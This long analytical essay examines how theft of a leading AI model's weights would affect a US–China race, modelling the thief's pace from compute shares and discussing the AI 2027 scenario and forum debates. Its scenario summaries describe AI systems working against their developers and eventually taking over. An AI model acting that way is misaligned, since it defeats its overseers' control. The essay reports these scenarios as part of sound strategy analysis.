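A stolen model that is better at research therefore becomes obsolete sooner. The copy with a multiplier of five is the thief's best model for only six weeks, but in that time it saves the thief's programme more than five months. The thief keeps that gain, and its next model can do research at least as well. These figures hold only if the programme gets the whole multiplier as soon as set-up is finished. The months saved are also relative to the thief's old schedule, not to the leader, who is using the same model.

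A stolen model used as it stands is worth most to those furthest behind. But a model at the level of late 2026 can automate only part of AI research, so as a researcher it is more useful to an established laboratory, which can supply the judgement, code and chips the model lacks. Similarly, stolen research helped East Germany most where it was already close to the West.

A thief without researchers would need a much more capable model. Clymer and colleagues described such a model as one that could, within about a year, improve itself or other AI systems enough to cause a catastrophe, with help from only "a handful of people with generic technical skills". They added that AI might never reach this level. None of the 2026 measurements show that it has, because the models in all of them were working with some of the best AI researchers in the world.

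### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

If a model did all the research, each improvement would speed up work on the next, but improvements also become harder to find. Each doubling of research speed would come faster than the last only if it took less than twice as much work. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, because the AI works twice as fast after each doubling. If each takes 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19.

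Davidson thinks the acceleration could sustain itself. As Transformer reported in 2025, he argued that only a few dozen people may be responsible for the biggest advances in AI, whereas automated laboratories could run thousands or millions of equally good researchers. He estimated that capabilities could grow a thousandfold in a year. He called limited compute "the strongest objection" to this, but thought AI might find ways to use the available chips far more efficiently.

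Greenblatt expects a smaller but still very large effect. His median estimate is that full automation, which he expects around 2030 or 2031, would produce four or five years of AI progress in one year. A laboratory can't expand its compute that quickly, so nearly all of the progress would have to come from software. He estimates that five years of overall progress would require around eight years' worth of software progress. Making five years of progress in one year would be roughly like getting from GPT-3 to Mythos without increasing training compute, when by his estimate Mythos used a little over a thousand times as much as GPT-3.

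Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the feedback would be so strong. In a November discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, Erdil put the chance of a large software-driven acceleration in the next three years at 10 to 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo put it above 50% and thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation of work in general was 2040. He accepted that better AI would use chips more efficiently, but thought the evidence was too weak to conclude that these gains would keep building on each other.

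Erdil argued in 2025 that automating research would help but would not produce enormous progress without more compute, and that models also need information about the real world that they can't work out by reasoning. He also said that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering tasks unaided. That is no longer true, but his arguments about compute and data don't depend on that claim.

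Evidence from 2026 has led people to expect faster progress. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which is less than METR found. Patel was sceptical at the start of the August debate, but by November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He was impressed by AI's success in mathematics, where models are good at solving problems but have yet to invent major theories. He argued that this limitation matters less in AI research, because laboratories want methods that work and have made most of their progress without much new theory.

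METR's study is good evidence that AI is helping, but it cannot settle the dispute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up so far. Anthropic's compute was still growing, though, and Erdil's doubt is about how far software can improve when compute isn't growing. One speed-up also can't show whether the next will take more or less than twice as much work.

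If Erdil is right, a thief gets a lasting but limited speed-up, and one who takes a few weeks to set up the model loses only a few weeks of progress. If Davidson or Greenblatt is right, those weeks could bring as much progress as many months did before, and the exact date of the theft would matter a great deal. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, worries about the second case. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argued that China could steal a superintelligent model during such an acceleration, and that laboratories should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect both their weights and their research secrets.

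## How far does the thief's supply of chips limit the gain?

A stolen model comes without the chips it ran on. The thief needs chips to run copies of the model, carry out the experiments those copies design, and train successors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) similarly divides the leading developers' compute into inference (running finished models), research, and training.

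The number of AI researchers a thief gains therefore depends on the thief's own chips. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run millions of copies of it. If the leader ran a million copies for research, a thief with a quarter of the leader's compute could run 250,000, and could do only a quarter as many experiments of a given size. The thief would need four times as long to train an equally large successor, or could finish in the same time with a quarter of the training compute. By Aschenbrenner's estimate of how fast methods improve, training with a quarter of the compute is as great a handicap as using methods 14 months out of date.

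A shortage of chips also matters more once AI does the research. AI researchers asked by the AI 2027 team guessed that they would progress 40% slower with a tenth of their compute, according to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. But they were imagining a laboratory that had lost chips and kept its staff. When the researchers are copies of a model, a laboratory with a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many of them.

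### Half the speed with a quarter of the chips

A thief with a quarter of the leader's research capacity would still advance at more than a quarter of the leader's speed, because research has diminishing returns. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard equation from growth economics, which in simplified form is

speed of progress = R^λ × (a factor that depends on how advanced the technology already is)

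R is the amount of research under way. λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the research doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as much research, because many of the extra researchers try the same ideas as their colleagues.

Just after the theft, both sides have the same model. Let c be the thief's compute as a share of the leader's, and suppose that AI labour and experiments both shrink in proportion to it. The thief's relative pace k, meaning its speed as a fraction of the leader's, is then

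k = (cR)^λ ÷ R^λ = c^λ

| Thief's share of the leader's compute (c) | k if λ = 0.3 | k if λ = 0.5 | k if λ = 0.6 | k if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 1/4 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 1/10 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 1/25 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The rule is a simplification, and the values of λ are only illustrations. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used 0.6 in their Forethought paper, but wrote that they knew of no good evidence for any particular value. Elsewhere in the paper, they apply λ only to researchers working in parallel, not to experiments. Under that version, a thief with a quarter of the compute would have a k of 0.33 instead of 0.44.

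The rule also assumes that AI does nearly all the research and that both sides know the same methods. A thief would progress more slowly than the rule predicts if it lacked the leader's unpublished methods, and faster if it had many good human researchers, at least while people still do much of the work.

Only the compute each side uses for AI development should count towards c. Suppose the leader has four times as many chips as the thief, but half of them serve customers. If the thief has no customers and uses every chip for research, c is 1/2 rather than 1/4. With λ = 0.5, this raises k from 0.5 to 0.7.

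### Can AI researchers make up for missing experiments?

Greenblatt thought that extra labour could replace some compute in AI research. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a fixed number of chips. If it is below 1, the chips set a ceiling on the speed of research, however many researchers a laboratory has and however clever they are. When labour and compute are equally important at the start, the ceiling, as a multiple of the starting speed, is

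2^(σ/(1 − σ))

| σ | Highest possible speed with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the starting speed |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that estimates from other industries imply ceilings on the gain of between 2 and 100 times. Davidson argues there that these estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They describe the effect of hiring more factory workers, not of making all the workers cleverer and faster at thinking. They also come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment varied about twofold, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. He thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible for AI, because so much labour could improve every part of the process.

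Davidson argues that research needs chips only to run experiments. If a laboratory learns to train equally good models with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that the important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, so they grow along with the models. Davidson answers that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet progress has not slowed.

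Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected data on staff, wages, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. If laboratories responded by using far more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. This approach gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, well above 1.

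They then repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The cost of each of these experiments had risen faster than wages because the models had grown. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

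These results can't settle the question. They rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio had changed. The first estimate is also fragile. It fell to 0.89 in a check that calculated chip prices differently, which changes the result from substitutes to complements.

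Whitfill and Anson Ho have since argued that better evidence will have to come from experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. According to a summary of their *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compute bottlenecks cut the returns to research by a factor of roughly three, enough to stop AI progress from accelerating by itself. Davidson expects chips to matter little early in an acceleration and perhaps a great deal later. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone will bring a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year.

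A compute bottleneck also limits the leader, which is its most important effect for the thief. Suppose both sides have the same model, the thief has a quarter of the compute, and k is 0.5, so the thief moves at half the leader's speed. If the bottleneck caps the leader at 32 units of progress a month, the thief can make 16 and falls behind by 16 units a month. If the cap is four, the thief can make two and falls behind by only two.

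Whitfill and Wu's equation, like most of its kind, assumes that doubling both labour and experiments doubles the total research effort, so a thief with a quarter of each has a quarter of the effort, whatever σ is. σ affects k only when the thief has a different mix from the leader, for example many skilled people and few chips. Those people can make up for some of the missing chips if labour can replace experiments, but otherwise many of them will be waiting for experiments to finish.

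A thief can also get more out of its chips by reducing the compute the stolen model needs. In Tadepalli's model, an AI workforce with a fixed number of chips can grow only through such efficiency gains. His central estimate is that the compute needed for a given task falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a thief with a quarter of the leader's chips could run as many copies after 18 months as the leader could on the day of the theft. The leader would have made similar gains by then, so the thief would still be behind, but it would have a large research staff by ordinary standards.

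Tadepalli found that an acceleration could be sustained with a fixed supply of chips and human staff in 49% of simulations. He warns that this figure is not a probability, and that the simulations leave out the compute needed for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### Models that are expensive to run

Ord argues that some models are less worth stealing because they need so much compute to run. Since OpenAI's o1, developers have improved results by letting a model work for longer on each problem. If a developer gets its gains this way, a thief who takes the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for every hour the model works. In an earlier version, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord pointed out that running a widely used model could cost much more than the training the thief had avoided. If each copy needs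 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies.

In the earlier example, the thief would have 2,500 AI researchers instead of 250,000, and the leader would have 10,000 instead of a million. The rule gives the same k, but the thief gains much less from the theft, especially if it already has a few thousand human researchers. Such a model could cost more than human staff at first, in which case a thief with few chips might prefer to hire people.

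Ord's argument applies only to the compute a developer spends when someone uses the model. Developers can also let a model think for a long time during training, keep its best answers, and train a new model to produce similar answers quickly. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way. The program played games using a slow search through possible moves, learned to predict the results of that search, and then repeated the process with its improved predictions. The gains are then in the weights, so a thief gets them without running the long calculations that produced them.

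### American and Chinese compute

Only a few countries could train successors to a frontier model, and China is the one usually discussed as a potential thief. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart based on Epoch AI and Federal Reserve data, gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, or about a fifth as much.

The gap in chip production is larger. American export controls restrict sales to China of the best AI chips and of the machines that print the smallest circuits. Huawei, China's main chip designer, therefore has to use a manufacturer that cannot fit as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's can. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about six million. Nvidia's best chip is also about seven times as powerful as Huawei's, so Huawei's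 total compute output is about 4% of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030. Anthropic's paper on competition with China cites an analysis of the two companies' plans that also puts the share at 4% in 2026, falling to 2% in 2027.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that is the usual unit of comparison. The true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate combines Huawei's chip sales with the amount of power the buildings could use, judged from satellite images of their cooling equipment. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

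| Comparison | China's share (c) | k if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI compute in China and the United States (MUFG) | 1/5 | 0.45 |
| The same, if the United States tightens its controls (a study cited by Anthropic) | 1/11 | 0.30 |
| Horinger and Colossus 2 (Cottier and Bye) | 1/14 | 0.27 |
| Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026 (Somala and Bye) | 1/25 | 0.20 |

The rule depends on the size of the thief's research programme relative to the leading laboratory's, and none of these figures measures exactly that. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They use or rent out much of it for other purposes, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's supply probably doesn't go to frontier laboratories.

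A government exploiting a stolen model could therefore get more chips by taking them from other users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100s. If China has 15% of that, it has about 2.6 million, more than twice as many as Colossus 2. Collecting them all for one programme would be disruptive, and they are spread over many sites. Being spread out is less of a problem for running copies of a model, which can work in different places, than for a large training run, in which the chips constantly exchange data. So a Chinese programme could probably put together a large AI workforce more easily than it could train a successor on the leader's scale.

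### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese laboratories have used foreign chips as well as those made in China. The technology writer Michael Parekh, in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), lists two ways they have got round the controls: smuggling Nvidia chips into the country and renting others in data centres just outside it.

Rented chips make up a large part of the supply. China has remote access to foreign computing power equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026 and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Huawei's entire 2026 output is equivalent to roughly 750,000 H100s, by Somala and Bye's figures. Counting only the chips inside China could therefore miss much of the compute it can use.

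Running a stolen model on rented chips would be risky, though. The thief would have to put the weights on someone else's machines, often in a country that wants good relations with Washington. The owner of the machines might discover the model or cut off access during a training run. The thief could reduce the risk by keeping the stolen model on chips at home and moving other, ordinary work to rented ones.

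These sources may be shrinking. Parekh reports that in November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved to block smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation all at once. It is too early to tell how well this has worked. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers are also avoiding American chips, even where the United States allows the sale. Analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90% of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

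### Could China outbuild the United States?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that China might "brutely outbuild the US". He expected China to find it much easier than the US would to build a computing cluster that draws 100 gigawatts. If he is right, c could rise above 1, and a Chinese thief would then advance faster than the laboratory it stole from.

He was right that China has more electricity to spare. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford's AI Index, writes that China's reserve margin (generating capacity beyond what it needs at peak demand) has never dropped below 80%, while the American grid suffers from decades of underinvestment. Hart reports that the Chinese government is aiming for 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of investment over five years. If officials measure capacity at the precision commonly used for training, that is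 about ten million H100s, or more than half of what the world has now. But the world's capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so ten million might be a small share by 2030.

China would struggle to fill a 100-gigawatt cluster with chips. The cluster would need about 350 times as much power as the AI buildings at Horinger, which can supply up to 286 megawatts to computers. With as many chips per megawatt as the three Horinger buildings already in use, it would hold more than 50 million chips, about 35 times what Huawei will make this year. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, but Somala and Bye estimate that these would perform like only about 80,000 H100s.

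Huawei is trying to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its planned systems would link 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's fastest links join 72 in a single rack. In a system that large, distant chips can't exchange data as quickly as neighbouring ones, and customers can't use the hardware's full power until Huawei improves its software. Somala and Bye think Chinese machines for printing the densest circuits probably won't be ready until after 2030.

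Anthropic therefore expects a shortage of chips to hold China back. It adds that a lead in compute becomes a lead in methods, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Epoch AI's figures support it for the next few years. Pukar Hamal, a technology executive quoted by Axios, also thinks China lacks the data and advanced chips to compete at the frontier.

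Aschenbrenner's scenario is more plausible for the 2030s, when China may be able to make the necessary machines and its spare electricity would become an advantage. A stolen model could bring that forward by helping engineers design chips and improve how they are made. Anthropic expects advanced AI to shorten semiconductor research. But building a factory and learning to produce chips without too many defects takes years, so a thief who needs more compute within months would gain little from this.

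### States with few chips

Aschenbrenner also named Russia, Iran and North Korea as possible thieves, none of which has an AI programme on the scale of China's or America's. Suppose such a state had 1,000 good chips and the leader used a million for research. With λ = 0.5, k would be about 0.03, so the thief would need more than 30 years to match a year of the leader's progress. In practice the thief would be even slower, because it could not train a large successor and would lack the staff for the parts of the research that the model can't do.

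For a state like this, the stolen model would stay about as capable as it was when stolen, however good it is at research. The state could have the model look for flaws in foreign computer networks, write propaganda, sort through intercepted messages or advise on weapons. It could fine-tune the model for these jobs with a modest number of chips. If open-weight models keep up with the leading ones, the state could download a better model for most of these jobs within a year.

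High running costs are less of an obstacle to someone who wants only a few very good answers, for instance on how to obtain chemical or biological weapons. Ord notes that such a person can use a great deal of compute on each answer. With enough compute, a weaker model might do as well as a stronger one that answers quickly. More models would then be good enough for the purpose, including some that can be obtained without theft.

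A state that can't build successor models could still give the weights to one that can, in return for money, weapons or access to the resulting models. The value of the weights would then depend on the buyer's chips and researchers, so a developer that worried only about thieves with large data centres would miss the risk from thieves who could sell to someone who has them.

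## Does the theft erase the lead or only shorten it?

On the day a thief gets the leader's newest model working, the leader no longer has a better one. Whether the lead comes back depends on k, the thief's speed of progress as a fraction of the leader's. People who think a stolen model soon loses its value are in effect assuming that the thief never improves it, so k is zero. Aschenbrenner's claim that the lead would vanish holds only if k is close to one or the race ends soon after the theft.

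### A simple model of the lead

Both views fit into one simplified model, which is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose the theft cuts the thief's lag to zero. Over the next t months the leader makes t months' worth of progress and the thief makes kt, so

lag after t months = (1 − k)t

The old lag, L, returns after

L/(1 − k) months

CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. With that as the old lag, the model gives these results:

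| k | Lag after 6 months | Lag after 12 months | Lag after 24 months | Old lag returns after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure snapshot) | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 months |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 8 | 8 | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 16 months |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 | About 27 months |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |

If chips alone determined k, the comparisons of Chinese and American compute would put it between 0.2 and 0.45 for a Chinese thief. The old lag would then return after 10 to 15 months. If k were above one, the thief would overtake the leader, and with a k of 1.2 the thief would be 2.4 months ahead after a year.

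Eight months may be too long a starting lag for some kinds of work. *State of AI* (2026), from the investor newsletter Air Street Press, argues that China is no longer six to nine months behind in coding by AI agents, and that the result now depends on who runs the test. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that China had gained on the United States faster than intelligence agencies expected. With a starting lag of four months, all the times in the last column halve.

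The lag stops growing at eight months because the thief can go back to following the leader. Before the theft, it kept pace from eight months behind, partly by learning from the leader's released models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites an argument that catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward. A thief with the leader's newest model has nobody ahead to copy, at least at first, so its k can be well below one even if it used to keep up.

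The model leaves out several things. A thief who needs a month to set up starts a month behind, so with a k of 0.5 the old lag returns after 15 months instead of 16. A second theft would cut the lag again. The leader might slow down to improve its security, or speed up because it now has a close rival. Either government might attack the other's data centres.

The model also assumes steady progress, whereas a laboratory that uses AI for research should speed up as its models improve. The formula still works if k compares the thief with the leader at the same stage of development. A thief with a k of 0.5 then takes twice as long as the leader did to complete each stage, so after 12 months it is where the leader was after six. The lag is still six months, but the leader may have made far more progress in that time than it would have at a steady pace.

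### When a short lag is a large gap

Suppose the leader's speed doubles every six months after the theft. In the second half of the first year, it makes as much progress as it would have made in about 17 months at its old speed. A thief with a k of 0.5 is six months behind at the end of that year. This lag is shorter than the eight months before the theft, but the gap in ability is about twice as large. By then the leader is also moving four times as fast as the thief, because it has better models and a better supply of chips. Dean is referring to this effect when he writes that a lead in AI research can compound.

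*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of automated research that runs ten times faster, compressing a decade of AI development into a year. At that speed, a two-month lag equals 20 months of progress at the old pace. A government that counted only the months might think the two sides were almost level.

Even a large gap could close quickly. If research runs into hard limits, the leader will reach them first and stop improving, and the thief will reach them some months later with models about as good. Those months could still be long enough for the leader to use its advantage.

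### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed scenario of a theft during rapid progress. It draws on trends, expert comments and about 25 exercises in which people played governments and companies. It includes enough figures to compare with the simple model.

In the story, by mid-2026 the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind the American leader, OpenBrain. China has 12% of the world's AI compute and is beginning to merge its best laboratories into one programme. Its leaders consider stealing OpenBrain's current model, Agent-1, which speeds up research on methods by about 50%. They think they may get only one chance and that a later model would be worth more, but if they wait too long, OpenBrain's security may become too strong to breach.

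They wait until February 2027 and steal Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's research on methods. OpenBrain notices the theft almost at once. The American president orders cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, but China has already moved 40% of its AI compute to a single site cut off from outside networks, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Russia also tries to steal the model and fails.

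In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has given Agent-2 further training by August and is two months behind OpenBrain. It has 10% of the world's compute, compared with OpenBrain's 20%, and its AI makes its research 10 times as fast, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain. Its overall pace is half of OpenBrain's. In the version where both sides keep racing, DeepCent is three months behind late in the year.

With a k of 0.5, the simple model would give a lag of three months in August, not the story's two. In the story, a Chinese spy kept sending OpenBrain's methods to Beijing until that month, which explains the difference. The story's lags of two months at six months after the theft and three months at about nine fit a k of roughly two-thirds. At that rate, the lag would return to its old six months in August 2028. In the story it never does, because OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, an AI far better than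 the best humans at every mental task, by the end of 2027.

After the theft, China trails OpenBrain by only two months, but that is a larger gap in ability than a six-month lag was in 2026, because research has sped up. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June to 25 in August, so in those two months it makes between 20 and 50 months' worth of progress in methods at the old human pace. In 2026, when its multiplier was 1.5, a six-month lead amounted to only nine months of such progress.

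The short lag matters most when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. Some want to go back to Agent-3. Others answer that DeepCent is only two months behind and that a pause could give China the lead. In one ending, OpenBrain continues. China offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause, but the American side refuses because it is winning, and the AI systems eventually take over. In the other ending, the committee overseeing OpenBrain votes six to four to slow down. Both endings start from the same lag, so even in the story the theft influences the decision but doesn't determine it.

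### Which assumptions decide the result

The speed of AI progress is the most important assumption. Only about ten months pass between the theft and superintelligence, too few for OpenBrain to rebuild its lead. AI 2027 says that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in its story. At a fifth of the speed, those ten months would become more than four years. With a k of two-thirds, the old lag would return after a year and a half, and the theft would have little effect on who reached superintelligence first.

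The timing of the theft matters for the same reason. If China had stolen Agent-1 in mid-2026 and then advanced at two-thirds of OpenBrain's speed, it would have been six months behind again by the end of 2027. Because it waits until February 2027, it is only about three months behind at the end of that year. A state that expects a short period of very fast progress therefore has good reason to save its best chance of a theft until that period is close.

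DeepCent also needs many chips. It has half of OpenBrain's compute because China gives almost all its AI chips to one programme, while the United States divides its chips among several companies. In the story, the American government prepares to take other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. DeepCent would then have a fifth of OpenBrain's compute instead of half. Under the chip rule with λ = 0.5, DeepCent's k would fall from 0.71 to 0.45, and the old lag would return after 11 months instead of 20.

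China succeeds in only one theft in the story, but in a follow-up, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), it succeeds in two. The follow-up begins with three American companies about a month apart and China more than six months behind. China steals Agent-2 and later Agent-4. The American government has Agent-4 shut down because it is probably working against its makers, but the Chinese laboratory has already used its copy to improve its own model, and by November 2027 China is ahead.

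The simple model with steady speeds can't produce that result unless k is above one. In the follow-up, the leader falls behind because it gives up its best model while the thief keeps it. A developer that finds a serious fault in a model can withdraw its own copy but not the thief's, so the more careful side can lose its lead even if it has more chips.

In *AI 2027*, the two sides' sabotage of each other's research has little effect on the race. A co-author later said in an online discussion that the team had assumed the effects would roughly cancel out, and that this was quite uncertain. If attacking were much easier than defending, both programmes might slow down.

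### Time for safety and negotiation

In another online discussion, in November 2024, the user tlevin gave a numerical example of how a theft can make a race worse even if the thief is much slower. A company or country, X, has a model that can automate 90% of AI research tasks. At full speed, X needs four months to train a significantly better model and another four to reach something close to superintelligence. Its rival, Y, has stolen the weights of X's current model but has only a fifth of the compute, so each step takes Y 20 months and Y would finish in 40 months, compared with eight for X.

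Neither side knows these figures exactly. X is 80% confident that each of its steps will take between two and eight months, and that each of Y's will take between five and 80 months. Since the ranges overlap, X can't rule out that Y will finish first. Both are very afraid of the other winning, and neither can check whether the other keeps a promise to spend half its compute on safety, so both race.

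After the theft, X can count on only the five months that Y would need in the worst case. Without the weights, Y would first need 12 to 24 months to build a model as good as the one X already has, so X could count on at least 17 months. The development takes X eight months at full speed, so it could spend more than half its compute on making its models safe. It would also have time to negotiate with Y and find ways to verify an agreement.

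The worst case should be corrected to about ten months with the theft and 22 without it, because five months is the shortest time for only one of Y's two steps. The theft still shortens X's lead by a year, but ten months is a little more than X needs at full speed.

Tlevin also thought it easily possible that Y would win, but the figures make that look less likely. If X's uncertainty about each side follows a log-normal curve (a bell curve on a scale where each step is a doubling) and the two are independent, Y is faster in about 9% of cases. The true chance should be lower, because a step that is unexpectedly hard for X will probably be hard for Y too. A government might still race to avoid a small chance of something it regards as almost as bad as extinction.

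The example also shows that the lag can understate a lead. When X finishes after eight months, Y is 6.4 months behind, with the abilities X had at 1.6 months. But at a fifth of X's speed, Y needs another 32 months to reach the point where X finished. A leader that stops to make its model safe can use this longer period if the thief can't speed up by copying what the leader releases or by stealing again. The leader also has to know how slow the thief is, which it doesn't in tlevin's example.

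Ryan Greenblatt described a similar danger in the same discussion. In his example, a company develops a model that speeds up AI research tenfold, mainly for commercial reasons and with weak security. China steals it immediately. The American government then secures the company, so China can't steal any later models. But the stolen model has already sped up China's research, and the United States races to build AI much more intelligent than humans to stay ahead. If the company had had strong security earlier, the United States would have had a longer lead and a better negotiating position, and Greenblatt thought it would probably have waited longer before building such AI.

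In this case, the theft does harm even though the thief never overtakes anyone. One reply is that the United States would have to pause anyway while it improved security. Greenblatt doubted that it would pause if progress was fast. He also thought a pause would be more useful later, once very capable AI could help with safety research.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, questioned the whole argument. He thought a race could be worse if each side feared that the other had a much better model and couldn't check. Suppose two countries are equally advanced, but each sees a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. Each invests more to be safe, sees the other doing the same, and invests more again. If each could obtain the other's models, they would know they were level. Companies and countries might also be less eager to race ahead if they expected rivals to catch up almost at once.

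Habryka compared this to counting an opponent's nuclear weapons. Tlevin replied that counting someone's missiles doesn't give you any, but a copied model is as good as the original and helps build the next one. Also, a country with several thousand nuclear weapons gains almost nothing from building more, while a country that stops improving its AI might fall far behind one that continues.

Habryka's point about uncertainty is sound, but theft is a poor way to resolve it. The thief learns what the leader has, but the leader may not learn how much the thief has done with the copy. In tlevin's example, X races because it is uncertain about Y. It would be better if both sides agreed to give each other access, though Habryka doubted that either could prove it was showing the other its strongest model.

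### One dominant power or several

A country far enough ahead in AI might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the standard term for being able to dominate all other countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that theft makes this less likely. They think a small lead in AI ability may not be enough for domination, however advanced the AI is. If ability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. The leader would therefore need a large lead, which rivals could prevent by repeatedly stealing its models.

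Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the thief must be good at using and improving the stolen model. In the simple model, this means that k must be high or thefts must be frequent. With a k of 0.2 and no second theft, the leader would regain most of its lead within a year. They also mention that military strength depends largely on many good weapons. Better AI might not produce those quickly, because factories and robots improve more slowly than software. That would give a thief more time to respond to the leader's progress.

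The main difficulty for this argument is fast automated research, which could turn a two-month lag into a very large gap in capability. The paper responds that such rapid progress also makes people more likely to lose control of their AI, in which case no country dominates. That is a good reason for the leader not to race, but it is not evidence that a thief would stay close, and a leader who kept control might still gain a decisive advantage.

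The paper then uses a simple game to examine whether a country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans in every mental field. It scores each outcome for one country twice, first as supporters of racing would and then taking the paper's own arguments into account. The scores are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| The country's choice | Score if its rival holds back | Score if its rival races |
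|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 (supporters of racing: 4) | 1 (supporters of racing: 2) |

The score for racing alone falls from four to three because theft, sabotage and the slow growth of military power make domination doubtful. The score when both countries race also falls, because of the risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the one that is better whatever the rival does. Their table supports this only narrowly, since racing still does as well as holding back in one case and better in the other. The case for restraint therefore depends on their further argument that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They describe their doubts about domination as inconclusive.

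A small lead makes domination harder, but Aschenbrenner feared that a lead of a month or two would leave no time for safety work. In Situational Awareness he added that China might win even if its models were no better than its rival's, and that a lead of only months in superintelligence could be decisive in war. If so, the leader would still have reason to race after a theft, but too little time to do it safely.

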